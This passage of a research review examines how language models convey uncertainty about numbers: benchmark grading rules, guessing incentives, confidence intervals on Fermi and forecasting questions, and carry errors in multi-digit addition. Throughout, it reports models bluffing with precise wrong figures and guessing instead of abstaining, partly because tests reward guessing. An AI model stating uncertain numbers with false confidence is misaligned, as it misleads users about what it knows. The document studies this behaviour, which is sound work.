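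However, the topics also differ in how obscure the answers are. A typical census question is how many children under five lived in New South Wales in 2001, a figure that few web pages mention, while a great many pages name Oscar winners. The set has no names as obscure as its census figures. The marking may also have been too harsh, because the models' error rates on mathematics were between 97% and 100%, even though that part of the set includes problems as easy as 1 + 1.

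Rahman and colleagues asked each question outside mathematics in 15 different wordings and measured how often the answers agreed. On the census questions, agreement was 0.07 for every model, or about one in fifteen, which suggests that almost every rewording produced a different figure. Gemini's agreement on the Oscars, by contrast, was 0.89. The measure counts two populations that differ by a single person as a disagreement. Even so, the models' answers showed a great deal of uncertainty about these numbers, which a reader who asks only once would not see.

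In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They drew 2,000 facts, 500 for each of four types, from Wikidata, a structured database that covers many of the same subjects as Wikipedia. They turned each fact into a question and counted an answer as correct if it matched the database once units and date formats were converted. The table compares GPT-4o's results on the English facts with its results on SimpleQA.

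| Type of answer | Correct, Chhikara | Correct, Shen and colleagues | Wrong, Shen and colleagues | Refused, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date or period | 39% | 63.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Number or measurement | 30% | 80.9% | 16.5% | 2.6% |
| Person (or organisation) | 29% | 65.8% | 31.7% | 2.5% |
| Place | 44% | 84.8% | 12.8% | 2.4% |

Numbers are near the bottom of one ranking and near the top of the other. English facts make up only part of each group of 500, so the four-point gap between measurements and places may be chance, but the gap of almost 18 points between measurements and dates probably isn't. Both rankings are for the same model, so the reversal must come from the questions and the marking. Numbers are not reliably harder than names or dates, because some are very hard and others, such as the measurements in Wikidata, are fairly easy.

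In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for this. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out and has to learn each one separately. Birthdays are their main example. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Census counts also have to be learned one by one. On this account, how often a fact appears in the training data matters much more than whether it is a number.

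GPT-4o's refusal rate, like its confidence, varied little by question type. It declined to answer between 2.4% and 2.6% of the questions of each type, although its error rate was more than twice as high on dates as on measurements. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* attributes this kind of behaviour to how models learn, because a model trained to continue text doesn't by default decline to continue. But models can depart from this default, since Claude Opus 4, from 2025, left 64.5% of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified* unanswered.

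### How tests mark a number

A model's measured error rate on numbers also depends on how strictly its answers are graded. OpenAI's original grading instructions for SimpleQA required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. One model answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018. The grader marked this wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578, a difference of 46 visitors.

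*SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question revision by researchers at Google, replaces this rule with ranges whose width depends on the kind of number:

| Kind of number | Margin | Share of numerical answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number counts up to 50, and values that are exact by nature | none | 44% |
| Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 42% |
| Most quantities above 10,000 | about 5% | 6% |
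| Codes, identifiers and faulty entries | left out of the scheme | 8% |

Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. That gain of 1.9 percentage points is about 20 questions, and only about 200 of the questions had numerical answers, so the share of numbers marked correct may have risen by ten percentage points. If strict marking lowered GPT-4o's score on numbers by as much in Chhikara's test, its true accuracy on them would be about 40% and its ECE about 0.43, which is close to its results for dates. Part of its apparent overconfidence about numbers could therefore be an effect of the marking, although its average confidence would still be about 83%.

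The revised grader treats doubt about numbers differently from doubt about names. If a model names Barack Obama's children correctly but adds that it isn't sure and would have to double-check, the answer still counts as correct. A wrong name counts as incorrect even with a hedge, as long as the model commits to it. For numbers, the instructions give the example of a reference answer of 120,000 with a range from 118,000 to 122,000. "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, so it gets no more credit than "I don't know", even though it is only 17% too low.

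*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth mark, "partially correct", for accurate answers with too little detail. One question asks for the energy content of coke, the fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. In the main score, a correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one and a partially correct answer earns nothing, so a rounded figure again scores the same as no answer.

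### Why a precise guess pays

Grading schemes like these may help explain why models state uncertain numbers so firmly. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers tune their models to do well on tests, and that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know" as long as *p* is above 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

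With numbers, this marking discourages honest approximation as well as abstention. Suppose a model's best information is that a town has between 9,000 and 11,000 inhabitants, with every value equally likely. Under a 1% tolerance, the answer "10,000" has about a 10% chance of being marked correct, while "between 9,000 and 11,000" is certainly true but gets no credit. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to prefer the single figure.

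The main score in *SimpleQA Verified* is not quite so one-sided. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. For *c* correct answers, *m* attempts and *n* questions, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{n + m}$$

An extra guess raises the score only if its chance of being right is more than *F*/2. This break-even point is about 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.6%, and about 17% for GPT-4o, which scored 34.9%. Both are far below the level at which a person would want to rely on a number. The score also penalizes caution heavily. Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, about the same as GPT-5's 53.8%. But it attempted only 35.5% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6%, so Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3% and GPT-5 scored 52.3%.

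Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence target *t* in its instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. The scheme of Jackson and colleagues, which deducts one point, corresponds to a target of 50%.

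A 50% confidence target would stop the model from guessing that the town has 10,000 inhabitants, but it wouldn't lead the model to give a range. The model's best answer would be "I don't know", even though it can estimate the population to within about 10%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish between errors of different sizes. A score that gives credit for a range, such as the interval score, suits numerical answers better.

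The argument about incentives doesn't measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from the way tests are marked. It also applies to every kind of fact. Numbers differ only in that an answer can be partly right in more ways, and the usual marking gives no credit for any of them.

### Rounding as a sign of doubt

A rounded number conveys doubt only if readers take a precise figure as a sign of confidence and models round more when they are less sure.

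The evidence on readers is indirect. Participants in the price experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues judged what a speaker meant, and a person can think a speaker means exactly, say, 51 dollars without trusting that figure more than a round one.

There is even less evidence on models, and it doesn't suggest that they round when unsure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They note that bluffs are often this specific, giving "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest. This example covers only one person's birthday and one model from 2025, and the prompt asked for a day and a month. Test questions also encourage specific answers. The Edinburgh Castle question asked for "the exact number of visitors", and the model called its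 slightly wrong figure exact.

A fair test would be to ask a model questions that don't specify how precise the answer should be, repeat each one many times, and check whether its answers are rounder on the questions where they vary more.

### Scores, words and refusals

How much doubt a model expresses depends partly on the form it has to use, so confidence scores that barely vary don't prove that the model can't tell which answers are shaky. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 450 short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the model learns that it isn't in the white one, which leaves it uncertain whether the pencil is in the blue one. Uncertainty was the right response in 300 of the stories, and the prompt set which of three ways the model could express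 it.

| How the model could express doubt | Uncertain stories in which it wrongly expressed certainty |
|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% |
| "I don't know" | 27% |
| A score from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as certain | 80% |

Mazzaccara and colleagues then searched the model for the features, or patterns of internal activity, that drive words such as "might". Amplifying the 20 strongest features corrected 32 of 34 errors when the model answered in words. When the model was also allowed to answer "I don't know", it switched to that answer in 30 of the 82 cases it had gotten wrong. When the model answered with scores, amplification corrected only 1 of 241 errors, because the model was already almost certain to write "5".

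The experiment tested one 4-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode off, using stories that test logic rather than recall. Larger models may well give better scores. Still, Chhikara also asked for a numerical score, which could partly explain why stated confidence varied so little across dates, numbers, people and places. GPT-4o's refusals on the Wikidata questions varied just as little, which suggests that asking for a score isn't the whole explanation.

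### Models of late 2026

No published study appears to compare confidence by type of answer for models released in 2026. The newest models in Chhikara's study date from 2025, and Shen and colleagues' breakdown by type covers only GPT-4o, from 2024. For current models, the best general evidence is how often they guess instead of declining to answer.

AA-Omniscience measures this. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and its original version had 6,000 difficult questions about business, health, law, science and other fields. The answers are short and exact, such as dates, names, numbers and locations. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The guessing rate, which Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did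 not get right:

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{abstained}}$$

In 2025 the rate was 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of all the models tested, at 39%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's was 16%. A model's accuracy is separate from its ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

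The rates for late 2026 aren't directly comparable with these because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and rewrote ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on the new set. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The company's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

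Some current models hold back when they don't know an answer, and others guess more often than not. But these rates combine all kinds of questions. If few of the questions have numerical answers, a model with an overall rate of 11% could still guess in most cases where it doesn't know the number.

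## Confidence intervals around estimated quantities

Researchers have several ways of asking a model how uncertain an estimate is. Some ask for a range at a stated confidence level, such as 90%. Some ask for a probability distribution. Others set the permitted error and ask how likely the answer is to fall within it. Researchers score ranges by coverage, usually together with the interval score.

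Early work trained models specifically to produce confidence intervals. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected IntervalQA, a set of about 30,000 questions with numerical answers. They trained small DeBERTa-v3 models, with at most 304 million parameters, to produce ranges at ten confidence levels from 50% to 95%, and the largest model had the lowest calibration error. Their method built each range outwards from the one at the level below, so a higher level always gave a wider range. Chat models answer each request separately, so their ranges may not widen as the confidence level rises.

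### Orders of magnitude in FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with FermiEval, a set of Fermi questions, which a person can answer roughly from a few assumptions. The questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition in the United States, and every answer is a whole power of ten. For example, the listed answer for the force, in newtons, on a tennis ball served at 120 mph is 3, meaning 10³. The researchers used 500 questions for fitting corrections and another 500 for testing.

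The prompt instructed the model to reason briefly and end with two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, giving a range from 10^*L* to 10^*U*. The two could be equal if the model was confident enough in a single power of ten. Each model gave ranges at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% confidence levels.

The main tests covered three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. The paper lists the Grok model as Grok-3-mini in its description of the models but as grok-4-fast-non-reasoning in its table of scores, so it isn't clear which one produced the results. Three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, were overconfident too.

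On average, ranges at the 99% level contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. These figures are for the raw ranges, before Epstein and colleagues tried to correct them with conformal prediction and token probabilities.

The flat coverage is more surprising than the low coverage. Going from 90% to 99% confidence reduces the allowed misses from one in ten to one in a hundred. If a model's uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 99% range would be 57% wider than its 90% range on that scale. Asking GPT-4o-mini for higher confidence evidently widened its ranges very little, or didn't widen them on the questions where the 90% range missed the answer. Coverage even fell when the requested confidence rose from 90% to 95%, which could not happen if every 95% range contained the 90% range for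 the same question. On at least 15 or so of the 500 questions, the true answer must have been inside the 90% range but outside the 95% range.

The interval scores are consistent with this. The penalty for a miss is 20 times its size at the 90% level, 40 times at 95% and 200 times at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose almost in proportion, from 27.9 to 55.6 to 237.6, so the misses shrank only slightly. Unless its ranges were enormously wide, nearly all of the score at 99% came from misses. Since the ranges missed the answer on 36% of questions, the average miss was about three powers of ten, or a factor of 1,000. A few extreme questions may account for much of this, because the answers run from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

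### The perception-tunnel account

Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with a hypothesis they call the *perception tunnel*. Under this hypothesis, everything a model has learned implies a probability distribution *F* for the answer, but each time the model answers, it uses only a slice of *F* that holds a share β of the probability, and treats that slice as the whole distribution. The slice runs from quantile *I* to quantile *I* + β, where *I* is a random point between 0 and 1 − β.

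To give a range at the level 1 − α, the model leaves out a share α/2 of what it sees at each end. Since the slice holds only β of the probability, this removes αβ/2 of *F* at each end:

$$F(L) = I + \frac{\alpha\beta}{2}, \qquad F(U) = I + \beta - \frac{\alpha\beta}{2}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the probability that *F* assigns to the range:

$$F(U) - F(L) = (1 - \alpha)\,\beta$$

The starting point *I* cancels out. If *F* itself is well calibrated, this probability is also the coverage. As the requested level approaches 100%, coverage levels off at β. (One step in the paper's appendix has (1 − α)/β instead. That must be a slip, because with a β of 0.65 it would make the coverage of a 90% range 138%.)

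A β of 0.65 is close to the best fit for GPT-4o-mini. The table compares this fit with a simpler hypothesis, that the model's intervals contain the true value 62% of the time regardless of the confidence level requested.

| Nominal level | Measured coverage | Tunnel with β = 0.65 | Level ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58.5% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 61.8% | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 64.4% | 62% |

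With 500 questions, each measured figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Their predictions differ much more at low confidence levels, which the experiment didn't include. A range at the 50% level should cover about 33% of the answers if the tunnel account is right, and about 62% if the level has no effect on the model's ranges. The fit is also weak evidence because β comes from the same coverage figures it is supposed to explain.

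The account does make one independent prediction. A model that answers the same question repeatedly should give ranges that shift up and down, because the slice starts somewhere new each time. Pooling these ranges would recover the full distribution. The α/2 quantile of *I* is (α/2)(1 − β), and adding αβ/2 gives α/2. So if an evaluator collects many lower ends and takes their α/2 quantile, the result approaches the correct lower end, whatever β is. The same approach works for the upper end. Epstein and colleagues prove this but report no experiment on it.

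They also suggest that a tunnel might arise because a model that reasons before answering settles on particular assumptions, so its range reflects only the uncertainty that remains under those assumptions. For instance, it might pick one figure for how long a racket touches a tennis ball and not allow for that figure being wrong.

The test's coarse scale, which uses only whole powers of ten, could explain part of the result. A model that assigns 70% probability to 10³ and nearly all the rest to 10² and 10⁴ should give the same range, 10² to 10⁴, at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. Coverage would then be the same at all three levels, but for a well-calibrated model it would be nearly 100% rather than 60%.

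Errors in the reference answers could lower the plateau. One of the paper's four sample questions is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the listed answer is 10¹³. The state's area is about 119,000 km², and each penny in a square grid takes up about 3.6 cm², so the answer should be roughly 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right but marked as a miss. Such errors would have to affect about a third of the questions to explain the whole shortfall, which seems unlikely, but they may well explain some of it.

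### Ranges from newer models

Larger and newer models also give ranges that are too narrow, but they do adjust them to the requested confidence level. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. In the main test, the models could search news articles published before then. No model's 90% ranges contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5%.

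Qin and Andriushchenko also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for ranges at 80%, 90% and 95%. All three widened their ranges at the higher levels, but not enough, and the gap between nominal and actual coverage grew. If a model's bell curve were simply 40% too narrow, the gap would shrink from 24 points at the 80% level to 22 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Under the tunnel account, the gap is (1 − α)(1 − β), which does grow with the level. But the gap would also grow if the models' ranges responded only weakly to the requested level.

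Most people who ask a chatbot for an estimate don't specify a confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out of the prompt, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%.

Coverage was also lower for larger answers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched once to 65% where it searched five times, probably because models searched more on harder questions. Some of the easier questions may hardly have required forecasting. For example, one sample question asks for the confirmed deaths in an air crash that happened months before the latest searchable articles. Coverage of quantities that were still uncertain may therefore be lower than the headline figures.

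In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about statistics computed from datasets on personality, health and jobs. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only between 9% and 44% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

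Hobor and colleagues estimate that the ranges would have to be 2 to 5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Their own formula makes them 4 to 10 times as wide, because it extends each range by 2 to 5 times the original full width on each side of the estimate.

The wording of the request may partly explain this. The sample question asks for "a 95% confidence interval" around a survey percentage, which in survey reports means the margin of error from interviewing a limited number of people, often only a point or two. A model that gave this margin would be answering a reasonable reading of the question, but the range would not reflect the model's own uncertainty about the percentage. Many ranges were also in the wrong place. On questions about percentages in the US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

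The two studies had different results on whether more reasoning helps. Hobor and colleagues found that models gave wider ranges at higher reasoning effort but covered no more of the true values overall. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, higher effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Neither study includes models from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 gives better ranges.

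### Complete distributions

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and Andreas) asked models for a whole probability distribution instead of a range. Its 178 questions concern averages and percentages from three datasets: job advertisements on Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook, and NHANES, a US health survey. Most questions combine randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is within a certain range. Such a figure has probably never been published, so the model has to estimate it from related knowledge.

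The model picked the type of distribution (normal, lognormal or beta) and its parameters. The prompt stated that the spread should reflect uncertainty about the average, not variation between individual people or companies.

Renda and colleagues compared each model's distributions with simple statistical estimates based on a few records, such as five patients, drawn at random from the same group. Across six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, the distributions were about as accurate as estimates from five records. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records.

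| Dataset | Against 5 records | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor (jobs) | 37.0% | 21.7% | 8.7% |
| PitchBook (company finances) | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| NHANES (health) | 74.3% | 59.5% | 37.8% |

The average of "about five" hides large differences. Salaries vary fairly little, so a handful of advertisements gives a good estimate of the average, and the model has trouble matching it. Company funding varies so much that even 30 companies may give a poor estimate of the average, which probably explains why o4-mini's result for funding didn't change.

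To score the whole distribution, Renda and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a predicted cumulative distribution *F* and a true value *y*, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\bigr)^2\,dx$$

Lower scores are better, and if the model puts all its probability on one number, the score is the absolute error. o4-mini's score was 2.42 times as high as the five-record estimate's on jobs, 1.17 times on health and 1.01 times on company finances. Only o3-mini beat the five-record estimate on any dataset; its score was 0.99 times as high on company finances.

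The link between confidence and accuracy was weak. On the health questions, models tended to give wider distributions where their errors were larger, so a reader could use the width as a warning. On jobs and company finances, the width was not a reliable guide to error. On company finances, the models were also more confident and less accurate than the five-record estimate. Changing the temperature, the reasoning effort or the system prompt made no important difference.

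An overconfident distribution can still help someone who has data to combine it with. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distribution with five real records, the result was closer to the truth than the records alone in about 70% of cases on all three datasets.

### A fixed margin of error

*LifeEval*, a test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), specifies a margin of error and asks the model for its confidence, rather than the reverse. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have reached. It guesses the age at which they will die and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Smaller margins make the question harder without changing anything else about it.

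No individual has to die for the test to be scored, because US life tables give the true probability. For a guess of age *k* and a permitted error of *r* years, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives to age *i*, given the age already reached, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. A margin of one year covers only three ages, so even the best guess usually has a low probability.

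| Permitted error | Average stated confidence | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| ±20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The 11 models were overconfident when the margin was narrow and underconfident when it was wide. Their confidence rose as the margin widened, but by far too little. Averaging over all margins would partly cancel these errors.

The averages combine two groups of models with very different calibration. For five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stated confidence averaged 53.5% and the true probability was 54.2%. For six chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The guesses were about equally good, so the groups differed almost entirely in stated confidence.

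Michael and colleagues also measured the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. The average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 reached 0.996, so its confidence was practically the same whether its answer had to be right to within one year or twenty.

These results may be a best case for the reasoning models. Their training data could have included the life tables, and a model that has memorized them can calculate the right confidence. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the task may not represent others. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

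### How people compare

People make similar mistakes in psychology experiments, where their 90% ranges typically contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) report that the width of people's ranges stayed much the same whatever confidence level the instructions asked for. GPT-4o-mini's flat coverage on Fermi questions looks like the same pattern, which the model may have learned from human text. Teigen and Jørgensen also found much less overconfidence at the 50% level than at 90%, as one would expect if people largely ignore the level. This is another reason to test models at 50%.

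*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) found that people are more overconfident when they give a single 80% range than when they estimate its lower and upper ends separately. There is less evidence that the form of the question affects models. Renda and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini for five separate percentiles instead of a distribution's parameters, and the change made little difference.

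Greater knowledge also had different effects in people and in Claude models. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) reports that experts' ranges were closer to the true value than novices' but also narrower, so they contained it no more often. Among the Claude models that Hobor and colleagues tested, the larger one was more accurate and its ranges contained the true value much more often, though still far less than 95% of the time.

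The most favourable comparison for models comes from finance. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for an 80% range for the next month. The ranges contained 76.9% of the outcomes and were far better calibrated than the forecasts of company executives in an earlier survey. But the executives were forecasting the whole market, and their question didn't include a table of past returns. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained 79.0% of the outcomes, slightly more than GPT-4o's ranges did.

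Research on people suggests why models do so well on this task and so badly on others. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people judge the natural variation of a quantity roughly correctly but don't widen their distributions enough to allow for their own ignorance. The results for models fit that description fairly well:

| Task | Main source of uncertainty | Stated | Actual |
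|---|---|---|---|
| Next month's stock return (Chen and colleagues) | variation visible in the supplied data | 80% | 76.9% |
| Age at death, reasoning models (Michael and colleagues) | variation recorded in published tables | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Quantities in future news (Qin and Andriushchenko) | future events and gaps in knowledge | 90% | 61.5–79.1% |
| Dataset statistics (Hobor and colleagues) | gaps in knowledge | 95% | 9–44% |

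This is only a plausible reading, because the models and prompts differ from row to row, and the chat models' poor results on age at death don't fit it well. If it is right, a model's range is more trustworthy when the prompt contains the relevant data than when the model relies on memory.

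## Errors in calculated numbers

A calculation prompt contains all the information needed to answer it, so a model that calculated reliably could be certain of its result. Language models are not that reliable without a calculator or code, but their mistakes follow patterns that help show which answers to doubt and how far off a wrong answer is likely to be.

### Carries in long sums

In ordinary addition, a column that adds up to ten or more passes a carry to the column on its left. People work from right to left, so they know the carry before they write the next digit. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to predict carries from columns it hasn't reached.

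Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B writes one digit per token, so they could match each digit to the hidden state that produced it. They describe the carry into a column with a running total, the *carry potential*. For column *p*, counted from the left, it is

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{j}}$$

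where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column *j* places further right. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the ones add up to 11 and the tens to 14, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this potential with some random noise and then rounds the estimate down. They call this the *noisy quantisation model*. The carry is wrong if the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If the noise follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of the potential, the error probability is

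$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed value falls more than *z* standard deviations above the mean. The first term is the risk of carrying too little, and the second is the risk of carrying too much. If σ is 0.1, a potential of 1.05 lies half a standard deviation above the boundary at 1, so the risk of a wrong carry is about 31%. A potential of 1.5 lies five standard deviations from both boundaries, so the risk is less than one in a million.

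Qwen3-4B's errors had roughly this shape, with peaks near whole numbers and few errors in between. The noise grew quickly as the model had to add more numbers. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

| Numbers added | Fitted σ | Risk at potential 1.05 | Risk at potential 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 16% | practically 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 34% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 42% | 4.6% |

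One of the paper's examples, with slightly longer numbers, shows such an error. The correct sum of 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401 is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, so the potential for the millions column is about 0.90. The model carried a 1 into that column even though the potential, while close to 1, was too low for a carry.

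Two further results support the account. Of 705 errors in one middle column, 657 (93%) were off by one, the error a wrong carry would produce. Wen and colleagues also pushed the hidden state in the direction that represents a larger or smaller carry. In their examples, digits near a boundary changed after a smaller push than digits far from one.

The formula predicts where errors occur better than how many occur. If the fractional parts are spread evenly, it implies an average error rate of about 0.8σ, or 4% of digits when σ is 0.05. About two-thirds of ten-digit sums would then be entirely right, but Qwen3-4B got only 28% right. So either the fitted noise is too low or many errors have another cause. The formula also gives a 50% risk of error when the potential is exactly zero, as it is in the ones column, which receives no carry. Wen and colleagues note that the first and last columns don't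 follow the pattern.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, offer the simpler explanation that models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9. A model that looks no further can't determine whether a carry from the ones will turn the 9 into a 10, so it has to guess the hundreds digit. They calculate that looking one column ahead should give the correct first digit 97.4% of the time, and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B scored between 94.6% and 98.0%.

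However, that calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Because 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, the rule should be right only about 95% of the time. Three of the four measured results were better than that, which suggests that the models use some information from digits further right. The noise account allows for this. The one-column rule gives a 50% risk of error for both 147 + 255 and 140 + 250. With σ at 0.05, the noise account gives 34% for the first, where the potential is 1.02, and 2% for the second, where it is 0.90.

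A language model can be less accurate on sums whose digits suggest a long chain of carries that doesn't occur than on sums with a carry in every column. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found this at three stages of a model's training. Accuracy was between 65.6% and 73.8% on sums where the chain doesn't occur, and between 96.8% and 100% on sums where every column carries.

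### Recovering the right digit

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state still contains the right digit when the model writes a wrong one. They trained one probe on that state to read the last digit of the column's own sum and another to estimate the carry potential. Their *consistency check* keeps the digit the model wrote if it equals the column sum plus a plausible carry, and otherwise replaces it.

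In the trillion-sized example above, the millions column adds up to 18, so the digit should be 8 without a carry and 9 with one. Suppose the probe estimates the potential at 0.93. With no tolerance, only a carry of 0 is plausible, and the check replaces the model's 9 with an 8. With a tolerance of 0.1, the potential could be from 0.83 to 1.03, so both carries are plausible and the check doesn't correct the wrong 9.

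The strict version of the check corrected 44.4% of the wrong digits but made 5.9% of the right ones wrong, and the share of entirely correct sums fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. With a tolerance of 0.1, the check corrected 30.5% of the wrong digits and made 1.9% of the right ones wrong. In the middle column with 705 errors, however, it corrected only 108, or 15%.

The probe's estimate of the carry was the main weakness. When Wen and colleagues gave the strict check the true carry instead, the share of correct digits rose to 96.0%. It rose to only 90.5% when they gave the check the true column sum instead. When they told the model that a step looked wrong and asked it to redo the step, it corrected fewer than one in a thousand wrong digits.

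A simpler probe, trained to read the correct digit directly, worked better than the consistency check in two of the three models:

| Model and task | Sums right, original | Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | Probe for the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three 10-digit numbers | 28.1% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, three 10-digit numbers | 31.7% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, three 12-digit numbers | 56.3% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

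These gains are too small to make long sums trustworthy. The result matters more for confidence, because the hidden state contains a usable but imperfect signal that a digit is wrong. A further probe, which only had to tell right digits from wrong ones, was correct 82.4% of the time on an equal mix of the two.

### Larger models

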